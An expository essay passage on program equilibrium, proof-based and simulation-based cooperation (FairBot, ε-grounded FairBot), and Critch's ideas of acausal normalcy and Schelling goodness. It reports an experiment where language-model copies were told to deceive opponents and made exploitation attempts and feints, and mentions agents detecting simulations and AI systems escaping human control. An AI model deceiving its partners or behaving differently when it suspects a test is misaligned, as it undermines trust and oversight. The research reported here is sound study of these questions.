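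### What a limit does to the proof

Let □ₖ*x* mean "*x* has a proof of at most *k* characters". Critch counts characters rather than lines because a three-line proof might contain a line too long for any computer to store. A FairBot with limit *k* cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem takes no account of length, but several of its steps make proofs longer.

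- Joining a proof of *x* → *y* to a proof of *x* gives a proof of *y* that is as long as both together, plus a fixed number of characters.
- Applying a general proof about all numbers to one particular number means writing that number out. In binary, a million takes 20 digits.
- PA can confirm that a proof exists, but the confirmation may be longer than the proof. Critch expects it to be longer only by a fixed multiple in a system designed to make proofs easy to check.

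Proof length matters because the theorem's premise is now weaker. The original premise is that any proof of *x* would make *x* true, but for two FairBots with a limit on proof length, only a proof within that limit would make them cooperate. The argument therefore fails if the proof it constructs is too long.

Critch's solution is to reason about every limit at once. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, and let *f*(*k*) be the length of proof allowed for it. The bounded theorem is:

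Suppose the system proves that, for every *k*, *p*(*k*) is true if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. Then the system proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

The theorem requires *f*(*k*) to grow fast enough to leave room for the length added by confirming a proof. If confirming a proof multiplies its length by a fixed factor, *f*(*k*) only has to grow faster than the number of digits in *k*. Setting *f*(*k*) equal to *k* is more than enough, since when *k* goes from a thousand to a million, its number of binary digits only goes from 10 to 20.

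This works because a single general proof covers every large *k*, and adapting it to a particular *k* adds little more than that number's digits. Suppose, for illustration, that the adapted proof takes 50,000 characters plus the digits of *k*. It is too long for a limit of 1,000 characters, but at a limit of 1,000,000 it takes just over 50,000 and fits easily, as it does at every higher limit.

For two identical FairBots, let *p*(*k*) be the statement "both cooperate when their limit is *k*". If *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, each program finds it and cooperates, so *p*(*k*) is true. This is the theorem's premise with *f*(*k*) equal to *k*, so both programs cooperate when *k* is above some threshold. If the limit is too low to complete any proof, they both defect. A FairBot with a limit is still unexploitable as long as the proof system is sound.

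### Different programs with different limits

Two strangers would probably write different programs and choose different limits. Critch extends the result to any two programs that are "fair", meaning that each cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Each program has its own basic limit, plus an allowance that increases with the length of its opponent's code.

The allowance is necessary because a proof about an opponent has to refer to the opponent's limit. If that limit had more than a million digits, a program restricted to a million characters could not write it down. The allowance Critch's theorem requires is modest if confirming a proof multiplies its length by a fixed factor. Seven times the square of the length of the opponent's code would be enough, which is seven million characters for an opponent whose code is a thousand characters long.

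For any two fair programs, there is a threshold such that they cooperate whenever both their basic limits are above it, even if the limits differ. PrudentBot is not fair in this sense, because it also requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot. Oesterheld observes that exactly which proofs the program searches matters more for PrudentBot, and that some questions about this remain open.

When programs finish their searches, the dispute about causal decision theory also has a definite order of events. Critch imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. By then the first has already found its proof, so nothing the second prints can affect it. A causal decision theorist could therefore advise the second to print "defect" and collect 3 instead of 2. Critch replies that no program can get that result against FairBot, because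 FairBot could not have found a proof that a defecting program would cooperate. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, but here the predictor's method is completely known.

### The cost of searching

Critch's theorem shows that a high enough limit exists but doesn't give its value, which may differ for each pair of programs. Two programmers who have never met can't be sure their limits are high enough. If either limit is too low, both programs may defect, though neither can exploit the other.

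A simple search also takes far too long. If proofs use 50 different symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible texts of just 100 characters. A FairBot could save time by first trying the proof that Critch's argument supplies, and searching through everything else only if that failed. It would then recognise another FairBot fairly quickly, but it might still have to run the whole search against an opponent that defected. It is also unclear how many useful programs are simple enough for anyone to prove what they will do.

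Programmers whose programs must finish within a time limit have used much cruder methods. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan describes a tournament for short JavaScript programs, which disqualified any that ran for too long. Many of the entries searched the opponent's code for a piece of text that would mean "I will cooperate" if it stood alone. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament, in about 2014, whose winner contained words that other programs were looking for and defected anyway. These tests failed because a program that would defect could still pass them, just as a dishonest borrower can pass a lender's test by looking honest.

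Duclaux and colleagues have written their version of the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Some of their results about particular pairs of programs still depend on an unanswered question about how long certain proofs must be.

### Running the opponent

A program can avoid searching for proofs by running its opponent and copying the result. If both programs do only this, they never halt. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a small change that solves the problem. His program, called ε-grounded FairBot, has two rules:

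1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and do whatever it does.

Suppose Row and Column both submit this program with ε = 0.1. Each time the program runs, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if the number is below 0.1. Row's decision might go like this.

| Level | Program running | Number drawn | What it does |
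|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The real Row | 0.62 | Runs Column |
| 1 | A simulated Column | 0.35 | Runs Row |
| 2 | A simulated Row | 0.81 | Runs Column |
| 3 | A simulated Column | 0.04 | Cooperates |

The simulated Row at level 2 copies this and cooperates, so the simulated Column at level 1 cooperates, and so does the real Row. The real Column draws its own numbers and may stop at a different depth, but it also cooperates, because every chain ends with a program that cooperates outright.

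The probability of exactly *n* nested runs is 0.9ⁿ × 0.1, and the average number is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 here. About one chain in a hundred is at least 44 levels deep. The probability that a chain never ends is zero.

To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose Row submits the program and Column's programmer considers alternatives. Let *x* be the probability that Column's program cooperates with Row's. Row then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, Column gets 1, plus 2 if Row cooperates, minus 1 if Column cooperates. On average, that is

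1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*x*] − *x* = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*x*.

When ε is below one half, Column's expected payoff increases with *x*, so Column does best by always cooperating. That gets Column 2, compared with 1 + 2ε for always defecting, or 1.2 if ε is 0.1. When ε is above one half, Column does better by defecting. Two such programs are therefore in equilibrium as long as neither ε is more than one half. Oesterheld uses payoffs in which cooperating gives the other player 3 instead of 2, which raises the limit on ε to two thirds.

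Row's program has sensitivity 1 − ε, in the sense used for lenders and predictors. Column gives up 1 by cooperating, which raises the chance that Row cooperates by 1 − ε, and Row's cooperation is worth 2 to Column. Column therefore breaks even if Row's program ignores its opponent half the time (ε = 1/2), and gains by cooperating if ε is smaller.

The calculation depends on Column's program being unable to tell whether it is making its real choice or running inside Row's program. It receives only Row's code in both cases, so Column's programmer can't write a program that cooperates under simulation and defects in the real game. Critch made the same assumption about the chooser in front of the glass boxes, but it is much easier to defend for a program whose only input is text.

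Unlike FairBot, Oesterheld's program can be exploited slightly. When ε is 0.1, it cooperates with DefectBot a tenth of the time, so it averages 0.9 while DefectBot averages 1.2. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces the loss from 0.1 to 0.01 but raises the average number of nested runs to 99.

In the interview, Filan calls this repeated simulation wasteful, since two proof-based programs need only enough time to find one proof. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that the software running the programs could analyse them first. It might detect that the chain always ends in cooperation and that every other level just copies the result, and so return "cooperate" immediately. That shortcut would be a simple proof about the two programs. Duclaux and colleagues regard simulation and proof as closely related, because a completed simulation is a proof of what the simulated program does.

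Oesterheld's program works much like tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Rule 1 corresponds to the first round, when there is nothing to copy, and rule 2 to every later round. Any strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move can be turned into a program in the same way, but one that also depends on the player's own last move can't, because the program has access only to its opponent's move.

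The program cooperates with CooperateBot, which Binmore would have regarded as a failure to exploit bad play. Oesterheld is unsure how serious a fault this is. If CooperateBot is just a rock with "cooperate" written on it, there is no reason to be generous to it. But another programmer may have submitted it as part of a plan. She could choose at random between CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot, a third that tests how others behave towards the second, and so on. Someone who exploits her CooperateBot would then lose the cooperation of her second program.

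### When a prover meets a simulator

Oesterheld's proof that FairBot and the ε-grounded program cooperate, from his 2022 note, assumes an unlimited search for proofs and has four steps.

1. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded program cooperates, either outright or by copying FairBot.
2. If it is provable that the ε-grounded program cooperates, then FairBot cooperates.
3. Therefore, if it is provable that the ε-grounded program cooperates, it does cooperate.
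4. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the ε-grounded program cooperates. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates too.

The program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate" has an easier task. It doesn't need Löb's theorem against the ε-grounded program, because it can prove this directly from the opponent's code, as in step 1, or against an exact copy of itself, because the two halves of the statement are then the same.

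Because the ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot by chance, Oesterheld changes PrudentBot to require only that its opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and the ε-grounded program then cooperate if θ is no more than 1 − ε. With ε at 0.1, for example, they cooperate and get 2 each if θ is 0.9. If θ is 0.95, PrudentBot defects and gets 1.2 on average, while its opponent gets 0.9.

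### Simulations that both players watch

In Oesterheld's program, each player simulates the other privately. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a device that shows both players the same simulation of their game before they choose.

A single simulation does not produce cooperation if the simulated players have no device of their own. Anyone who sees a simulation then knows that she is in the real game and has nothing to lose by defecting, so both players defect. Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated players the same device, which shows them a further simulation, and so on. To keep the chain finite, the device runs no simulation 1% of the time. The players at the bottom of the chain choose without seeing anything, those above them see what happened below, and the real players see the whole sequence. Only the real players' choices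 determine the payoffs.

Suppose each player cooperates unless she has seen someone defect in a simulation, in which case she defects. A player who has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real, however many simulations are below her. If she is real, defecting raises her payoff by 1. If she is simulated, the players above her will see her defect, so the real players will both defect and the real version of her will get 1 instead of 2. Defecting therefore lowers her payoff by 0.98 on average. Cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as the device works at least half the time.

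This game is equivalent to a repeated game in which nobody knows which round is the last. The bottom simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. Requiring the device to work at least half the time is therefore the same as requiring at least an even chance of another loan in repeated lending. The equivalence also holds for more than two players.

Kovarik and colleagues assume that simulated players care only about what happens in the real world. Critch needed the same assumption about the model's goals, and it is reasonable for programs whose owner cares about real results. But a player here cooperates because others may see what she does. A causal decision theorist can accept that reason, so cooperation doesn't require anyone to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The players also avoid most of the dispute about Sleeping Beauty, because each can count the simulations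 below her and no two versions of her see the same number. The two methods that gave Newcomb's chooser different odds of being a simulation agree here.

Because of the equivalence, the simulations also have the weaknesses of repeated games. If everyone knows that the device will run exactly 100 simulations, the backward induction argument against repeated lending applies, and the players defect at every level. Even when the length is uncertain, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and so do some very unfair arrangements. One player could insist that, whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten, it defects while the other cooperates, and threaten to defect for good if the other refuses.

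The players must also be unable to distinguish a simulation from the real game. Kovarik and colleagues describe a case where this is easy to arrange. Alice and Bob would each give a large sum to a charity if the other did. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to 100,000 dollars for each of them, and each sends her a program that takes a list of earlier donations and returns an amount to donate. Cecile runs the nested simulations and donates what the final run returns. The programs receive only lists of numbers, which don't reveal whether a run is real. If the programs had to make the payments from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing copies of the banks' systems. A capable agent in a rich environment might find a way to detect the simulation.

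### Agents that predict their own choices

FairBot and Oesterheld's program both need the other program's code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that lack this access and learn about one another by observation. Each agent forms beliefs about a universe that includes itself, so it predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe. In the standard theory, an agent treats its own choices as separate from the world it forms beliefs about.

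An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. The agents may be similar because they share an origin, as two copies of the same AI model do, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem. An agent that reasons this way follows evidential decision theory, and so cooperates in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose an agent assigns probability *s* to the other player making the same choice as it does, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is then worth 2*s* on average. Defecting is worth 1 if the other player defects and 3 if it cooperates, which averages to 3 − 2*s*. Cooperating is better when *s* is above 75%.

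Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent does what is best given how similar the agents really are. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents' behaviour approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium over time and, under further conditions, an embedded equilibrium.

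The proofs require each agent to give some initial probability to the true universe, which contains both agents and the ways they learn. This is hard to guarantee, because adding the second agent's policy to the possibilities the first considers may change the first agent's best policy. We then have to add that new policy to the second agent's possibilities, which may change the second agent's policy too, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents can use a prediction method that lets them reason consistently about universes in which other agents use the same method. Agents using it start by treating every computable universe as possible and give more probability to those with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so these agents begin by expecting some similarity.

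These results do not require agents to read each other's source code, but they do require each agent to weigh every computable universe, which no real machine could do. They also do not guarantee cooperation. An agent may expect some similarity but less than the 75% that the dilemma requires, and if two agents believe that their choices are unrelated, defecting is best given those beliefs.

### Language models as players

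Language models can read code without proving anything about it or running it to the end. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses them as "approximate interpreters" of other players' programs.

 The aim of this 2025 paper is a practical form of program equilibrium in which no player has to find a proof.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models can read such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. Each model read a strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the strategies to check the predictions.

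The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, made correct predictions for 87.6% of the original programs. Its score hardly changed when the researchers removed comments and replaced the programs' revealing names (88.0%), and fell only to 84.2% when they scrambled every name in the code. The models were therefore following the code's logic, not just recognising famous strategies by name. Some weaker models did badly unless the researchers asked them to reason step by step, which raised one model's score from 40.2% to 79.7%. Programs that made random choices were harder for all the models to predict.

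These scores are well above the 75% that constrained maximisers needed in an evenly divided population, but the models had an easier task. They had to predict how a program would treat an opponent that always cooperates, which involves no regress. A player in the program game has to predict how the other program will treat the player's own program, and that may itself depend on a prediction. Newer models would probably score higher, since the ones tested are no longer the strongest available.

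In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. In each stage, both players wrote a program and the two programs played ten rounds. Players could read their opponent's previous program before writing their next one. The researchers told some players only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive when it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a coin-collecting game on a grid.

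Players instructed to deceive made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the instrumental argument, because the players met repeatedly, which gave them ordinary reasons to avoid retaliation, and because every program came from the same model. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which agents that learned by trial and error did not settle on cooperation, even though they were transparent to each other.

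Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program could learn about its opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and also led to more cooperation in simulated populations where higher-scoring programs became more common.

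## Whether the proofs carry over to agents who cannot read each other

FairBot can rely on its opponent because it can read the opponent's source code. Two people can't read each other that way, and neither can two civilisations too far apart to exchange a message. Critch thinks that people still sometimes reason like FairBot, and that distant civilisations could reason their way to shared norms such as honesty. If he is right about the civilisations, step 4 of the argument for trustworthiness (that other agents treat the trustworthy better) might hold far beyond human society.

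### Löbian cooperation among people

Critch calls cooperation *functionally Löbian* when people cooperate because they expect each other to. He calls it *procedurally Löbian* when the steps that lead them to this expectation also resemble the proof of Löb's theorem.

In his example, he is spending time with a group of people and wondering whether they will end up doing something cooperative. In the table, *x* is "we will all cooperate", and □ means that a feeling "checks out" when he examines it, however a person does that.

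| What he notices | Matching line of the proof |
|---|---|
| A tentative feeling, Ψ: "if this feeling checks out, we will all cooperate" | Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → *x*) |
| The feeling contains little except the expectation of cooperation, so if the feeling checks out, the expectation does too | □Ψ → □*x* |
| If the expectation checks out, he will feel part of a team and want to do his share, and he thinks the others are the same | □*x* → *x* |
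| The tentative feeling now seems true | □Ψ → *x*, which is Ψ |
| The feeling checks out, so they are going to cooperate | □Ψ, and therefore *x* |

Critch estimates that about 40% of his own instinctive cooperation in groups is functionally Löbian, including about 10% that is also procedurally Löbian. He bases these figures on introspection and cites no psychological studies. He thinks they could be higher for other people, because he is somewhat disagreeable by nature.

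Much cooperation doesn't count here because it isn't a response to expected cooperation. Someone who feeds a hungry stranger out of pity expects nothing in return. A farm inspector who picks up her partner every morning because it is her job might continue even if she learned that he was under investigation for embezzlement. A tit-for-tat player responds to past cooperation. Some cases are unclear. If Bob's niceness to you seems to be 5 out of 10, you might respond with 6, he with 7, and so on up to 10. You could be repaying his past kindness or anticipating more of it.

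Critch says that Löb's theorem is not a theorem about people, whose reasoning is neither perfectly logical nor perfectly self-referential. When its premise is roughly true of a group, its conclusion is only sometimes true. Suppose two friends are in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, but each gets an extra 2 from the satisfaction of having done her part if both cooperate. If one friend puts the chance that the other will cooperate at *s*, cooperating is worth 4*s* to her and defecting is worth 1 + 2*s*, so she cooperates when *s* is above one half. Both cooperate if they start at 60%, and both defect if they start at 40%, so either expectation comes true. The friends can therefore both end up defecting, which two FairBots could not.

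The friends also need that extra satisfaction, because without it a friend who was certain of the other's cooperation would gain 1 by defecting. Critch's account plausibly describes how cooperation starts among people who enjoy being part of a team, but it gives someone who wants only the money no reason to cooperate. It also doesn't fit the borrower, who has nothing left to expect from the lender once the loan is made. Of Critch's examples, the inspector who does her duty regardless of what others do comes closest to a trustworthy disposition, but Critch excludes her because her cooperation doesn't depend on anyone else's.

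### Agreement without contact

In 2023, Critch turned to agents who can never communicate. A deal between such agents is called *acausal trade*. Each does something the other wants because it has worked out that the other will do the same. In the usual story, humans care about animals and an alien civilisation cares about beautiful paperclips. The humans simulate the aliens, who are simulating the humans, and so on. Eventually the humans make some paperclips, and the aliens give some animals happy lives.

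Critch thinks the simulations are unnecessary. Each agent can instead write out an argument about the other, and Payor's lemma shows that such arguments can be finite. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) illustrates the difference between simulating and reasoning with a short computer program. A reader who correctly says that it prints 1002 has probably never thought of the number 501, so she has reasoned about the program without running it in her head.

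Critch also thinks a civilisation does better to produce what many others would value than to look for a single partner, since many others can reward it at once. It can also influence what the others tolerate, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade. The result would be more like a society with norms than a series of private bargains. He calls this "acausal normalcy" because he expects many of the norms to be ones people already accept, such as nonviolence, honesty, integrity and mercy.

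A civilisation arrives at a norm in this way by considering whether others reflecting on the same norm would support it, and supporting it if they would. Critch thinks moral philosophers have been doing something roughly like this for a long time. His best candidates for shared norms concern boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. For example, people should ask before entering someone's home, and aliens should ask before visiting Earth. If beliefs have a boundary too, a norm of honesty follows. Someone who lets you influence her beliefs is entitled to beliefs that are true and helpful.

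The mathematics does little to support this attractive list. A six-line proof is easy for agents who know one another's rules, like the three farmers' programs, but a distant civilisation has no code for others to read. One reviewer of Critch's argument doubts that proofs are the right model, because searching for them is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the results naturally far beyond FairBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Payor's lemma also works for any statement *x*, good or bad. The same reviewer imagines that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason that humans haven't discovered. If they all applied Critch's rule to "nobody draws spirals", they would all stop drawing them.

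Distant partners also have to satisfy step 2, which requires their forecasts to depend on what the agent would really do. A comment in *Who's afraid of acausal trades* asks why anyone should put out an apple for a partner he can't contact if the partner will do the same thing either way. He has a reason only if the partner's expectation somehow depends on whether he puts out the apple. According to another comment there, each side knows only what it can deduce about the other from its general model of the universe. A civilisation in that position might conclude that 80% of civilisations keep their word. But like the lender's use of postcodes, this forecast would be the same even if our civilisation was about to break its word. A functional decision theorist can reply that many of those civilisations reason as we do, so our decision is also theirs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, that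 reply needs a 75% chance that the other side will make the same choice.

There may not be many real partners either. Another sceptic suggests considering every program in some simple language, not just those selected because they would cooperate. Networks of programs that trade without contact might be very rare, and programs that "traded" by mistake with nonexistent partners might greatly outnumber them.

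### Norms or a merger

Wei Dai asked Critch why distant civilisations would settle on norms. Each could instead work out its ultimate values and express them as a utility function, which scores every outcome by how much the civilisation wants it. They could then merge these functions into one and jointly pursue whichever outcome scored highest.

Critch replied that a merger is risky for those who join it and needs rules of its own. Suppose two civilisations have 100 units of resources to divide, and each values every unit it gets at 1. If they maximise the sum of their utilities, every division scores 100. But if one changes itself to value each unit at 10, the sum is highest when that civilisation gets everything. If they maximise the product instead, the best division is 50 each, with or without the exaggeration. Before merging, the civilisations have to choose between such methods and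 decide what to do about members who exaggerate. Critch therefore thinks questions about boundaries come before questions about utility. The civilisations would also have to check that no group of members could do better by leaving and merging against the rest.

This is a good reply to the suggestion that a merger could replace norms, but it gives less support to the particular norms Critch has in mind. Civilisations negotiating a merger would need to trust one another, but they could agree on strict rules among themselves and none for outsiders, and after merging they would have no one inside left to betray.

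Wei Dai's second worry was that most of the participants might be AI systems that other civilisations had created by accident, with goals nobody intended. He thinks humanity is at high risk of losing control to AI, and sees no reason to consider our civilisation unusual. Another commenter expects the most influential participants to be aggressive expanders, because they would acquire the most resources. Such agents could still want partners who keep their word, so this doesn't refute step 4, but it makes the rest of the norms much harder to guess.

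Vladimir Nesov accepted that people might be able to work out the norms, but doubted that they matter yet, because norms describe a settled state and he didn't think the years before superintelligence would be settled. He compared humanity to explorers entering a jungle unprepared, who can't count on its inhabitants' norms to protect them even if the inhabitants deal with one another in an orderly way. Critch largely agreed. He had already said that the norms are probably not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically, and he thought it quite likely that humans will destroy themselves with AI fairly soon. The norms therefore give a reason to be trustworthy only where somebody already acts on them.

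### What a cosmic population would answer

*Schelling Goodness* tries to explain why reasoners would choose honesty rather than a ban on spirals. It starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate without communicating. Suppose you and a friend have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day but haven't fixed a time or place, and you both know that the phones and the internet are down. You will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. If ten strangers are trying to join you, Critch says, you should feel more confident in that choice, because a large group is easier to predict than one person. For example, if 60% of people would name the tower, there is a 60% chance that one stranger will, but the chance that most of a group will is about 75% for eleven people and 98% for 101.

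Critch applies this idea to moral questions. He considers asking every member of a population the same question separately, when they all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. He calls the most common response the population's *Schelling answer*. His population includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. Its members share no history or biology, so they have to rely on very general facts about what helps civilisations survive and grow. The questions are also limited, so answering that stealing is "bad" means only that it counts against an act, all else being equal.

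His main example is stealing. He defines it as violating the resource boundaries of an agent that can coordinate with others, without that agent's permission and in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. His argument has five steps.

1. It is easy to see why a civilisation would have a norm against stealing. Its members can't carry out complex plans unless they can rely on having certain resources.
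2. It is hard to describe a successful civilisation whose norm is that stealing is good. Everyone would have to spend heavily on guarding what they had.
3. Other reasoners will notice this difference, because the first case is so much simpler to make.
4. Since they are all looking for the most common answer, noticing the difference makes each of them more confident that the others will say "bad".
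5. Therefore "bad" is the Schelling answer.

Stealing is also possible between groups and between civilisations, so a norm against it can help a larger community form at each scale. A similar argument would show that betraying trust is bad, since nobody could lend or delegate anything in a civilisation that approved of betrayal.

Much depends on the choice of population. A Parisian commented that he first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame, and that an AI model chose the Eiffel Tower when he asked in English and Notre-Dame when he asked in French. Critch suggests making the choice less arbitrary by starting with any broad population, asking what populations its members would consider, averaging their answers and repeating the process. He thinks "stealing is bad" would more likely than not remain the Schelling answer throughout.

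One commenter feared that this process would favour agents who think that only they themselves exist. A simple calculation supports this fear. Suppose 90% of the population takes a broad view and gives 10% of its weight to these solitary agents, who give all their weight to themselves. The share with the broad view falls to 81% after one round, 73% after two and less than 1% after fifty. Critch answered that civilisations grow better when their members are aware of one another. That is a reason to expect few solitary agents at the start, but they still take over through repeated averaging if the others give them any fixed share of the weight.

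### From knowing a norm to keeping it

An agent can know the Schelling answer without acting on it. Critch recalls communities where people trying to match each other's survey answers would have said that sex before marriage was bad, although most of them were having it. A norm could even be the Schelling answer if only 1% of the population followed it and nobody followed its opposite. Critch distinguishes knowing the answer from acting on it, so his five steps don't show that anyone treats trustworthy agents better.

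He gives three further reasons why an agent with almost any goals should take the norms into account.

- If others can recognise it as following simple and widely accepted norms, it will have more potential partners.
- It will avoid the costs of betrayal, which include retaliation and the continuing expense of having enemies.
- It will help Earth's civilisation look like a promising partner and not a threat that others need to contain.

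The first two are steps 3 and 4 of the instrumental argument. *Schelling Goodness* adds an explanation of how strangers with nothing in common could know which conduct to look for in a partner. They still have to find out whether a particular agent behaves that way, and then act on what they find. Even if every lender agrees that defaulting is bad, a borrower does better by defaulting when most lenders can't recognise a future defaulter and would lend to him anyway.

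The third reason is weak for any one person. If eight billion people each have an equal effect on how Earth appears, a borrower who could gain 150 by defaulting would have to value Earth's good name at more than 1.2 trillion for his share of it to outweigh the gain. This is the farmers' problem with the common fund on a much larger scale. A government or a powerful machine might have a large enough effect for the reason to matter.

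Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, asked what he was meant to do with the idea. He would rather act on his own considered morality, and he doesn't need to coordinate with distant civilisations at present. He also suspected that if you asked the cosmic population whether to follow your own morality or the cosmic Schelling answer, it would tell you to follow your own. Critch found this reasonable. He claimed only that the norms deserve some weight, partly because humans and AI systems would be less likely to end up in a mutually destructive conflict if both gave the norms some attention. This position is sensible, but it is much weaker than the claim that an agent has a reason to honour trust when it would gain from betrayal.

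### Davidad's largest coalition

In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), Vals and davidad discuss a more ambitious argument. Davidad, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, offers it in explaining why he has become more hopeful about AI. The argument depends on minds elsewhere forming models of us, and it has four premises.

1. Every logically consistent universe exists, and minds in some universes simulate others.
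2. A way of being has more reality, or what he calls "reality-juice", the more such minds choose to simulate it.
3. These minds choose what to simulate by a common policy that increases their own reality. Davidad compares them to websites that linked to one another to rise in early search rankings.
4. One coalition of such minds is the largest.

He concludes that this coalition's preferred ways of being are the ethical ones. He also infers four things about its policy. The policy must be easy to work out, since its followers have to find it independently. It must benefit everyone involved, because nobody can invade a universe they can't reach. It must make room for many kinds of mind, since a more diverse coalition can draw on more worlds. And it must use information from the simulated worlds, because simulating a world and ignoring its contents would be the same as not simulating it. He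 thinks an alien simulator might value our world for forms of art that the simulator would never have invented.

Even if all this is true, the borrower has a reason to repay only if repaying makes the coalition more inclined to simulate people like him, and he wants that. The requirement that everyone should benefit counts in favour of repaying, since a default leaves the lender with 0 instead of 100, but the coalition may not count her among those who should benefit. The interest in diversity and information could favour defaulting, because a world with some traitors may be more informative than one without. And a borrower who wants 300 for himself has no evident use for more reality-juice. Davidad's argument gives an instrumental reason only to agents who want to be simulated more, or who want something that depends on it.

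A commenter on the conversation calls the theory "only a promissory note" and asks how robust the definition of the largest coalition is and whether that coalition is compatible with human flourishing in the near term. Davidad admits he has not written a complete account.

### Stealing from outsiders

Many societies have condemned theft among their own members while praising raids on their neighbours. A commenter on *Schelling Goodness* suggests that members of such a society would find Critch's question unnatural, because it combines two different acts. If you asked about each separately, they would agree that stealing from insiders is bad and expect others to agree that stealing from outsiders is good.

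Critch replies that theft between groups is theft within a larger community that could include both, and that such communities do better without it. Even raiders could see this and give the right answer, though they might go on raiding. He concedes that it might well be better to steal from outsiders than from insiders, if those were the only choices. The commenter found the point about scale plausible but noted that laws are harder to enforce in larger communities. A raiding society may also do well for a long time before any larger community exists. Another commenter raised the case of civilisations with no causal contact, which can't form a community in the ordinary sense. The norm against theft might extend to them if successful civilisations learned it from dealing with neighbours and then applied it more widely.

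Wei Dai doubts that every civilisation would see stealing as an important question. When he uses AI agents to write software, he regularly shuts down those that have gone wrong and takes back their resources, and his agents do the same to their own subordinates. He imagines a civilisation made up entirely of such agents serving one central intelligence, which has taken over its planet by conquest or the threat of conquest. Its members might think stealing was good, because asking permission wastes resources, or might never think about it. On this view, "stealing is bad" is a prominent norm for humans because our values unavoidably differ and we can't create loyal agents to make full use of whatever we seize.

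Critch answered that he had started from the boundaries that separate agents from their surroundings, not from human concerns about theft. He noticed that agents who last tend to have their boundaries respected, and looked for a word for violating them. This explains his choice of example but doesn't really answer Wei Dai. If enough of the cosmic population belongs to civilisations with one will, its members have little experience of the problem that the norm solves. The same doubt applies to trust, because an agent whose subordinates all share its goals never has to wonder whether they will betray it.

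### Whether the weak are covered

The definition of stealing in *Schelling Goodness* covers only losses that upset expectations, and only when the victims are capable of coordinating with others. Critch leaves out stable predation and parasitism because the parties expect them. Read literally, the definition would also leave out a village whose stronger neighbours took part of every harvest, once the villagers expected it. Betrayal is different because trust involves an expectation that the betrayal upsets. For example, a lender who is cheated did not expect to be, since otherwise they would not have lent.

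One commenter asked whether it is good or bad to exploit sentient beings who have no effective power, and thought the cosmic Schelling answer was "good". Critch disagreed, though he was less confident about this than about stealing. He argued that any agent might one day become powerless, so most would like a kind of cosmic insurance in which the strong show mercy to the weak.

This is a good reason to support a norm of mercy, but a much weaker reason to obey it. Suppose a strong agent could gain 10 by exploiting a weak one. It thinks there is a 1% chance that it will one day be powerless, and it would lose 2,000 if it were exploited then. Under universal mercy, it gives up the 10 but avoids an expected loss of 20, so it should support the norm. But showing mercy itself is worth giving up the 10 only if this makes stronger agents at least 50 percentage points more likely to spare it later.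 If the increase is 10 points, the expected benefit is only 2.

The commenter replied that no powerful beings have come to help the powerless on Earth, and that the first aliens we meet will probably be more pragmatic and expansionist than we are. Critch repeated that a norm can be widely recognised without being widely enforced, and added that anyone observing Earth, now or later, might judge how dangerous we are by how we treat sentient life here.

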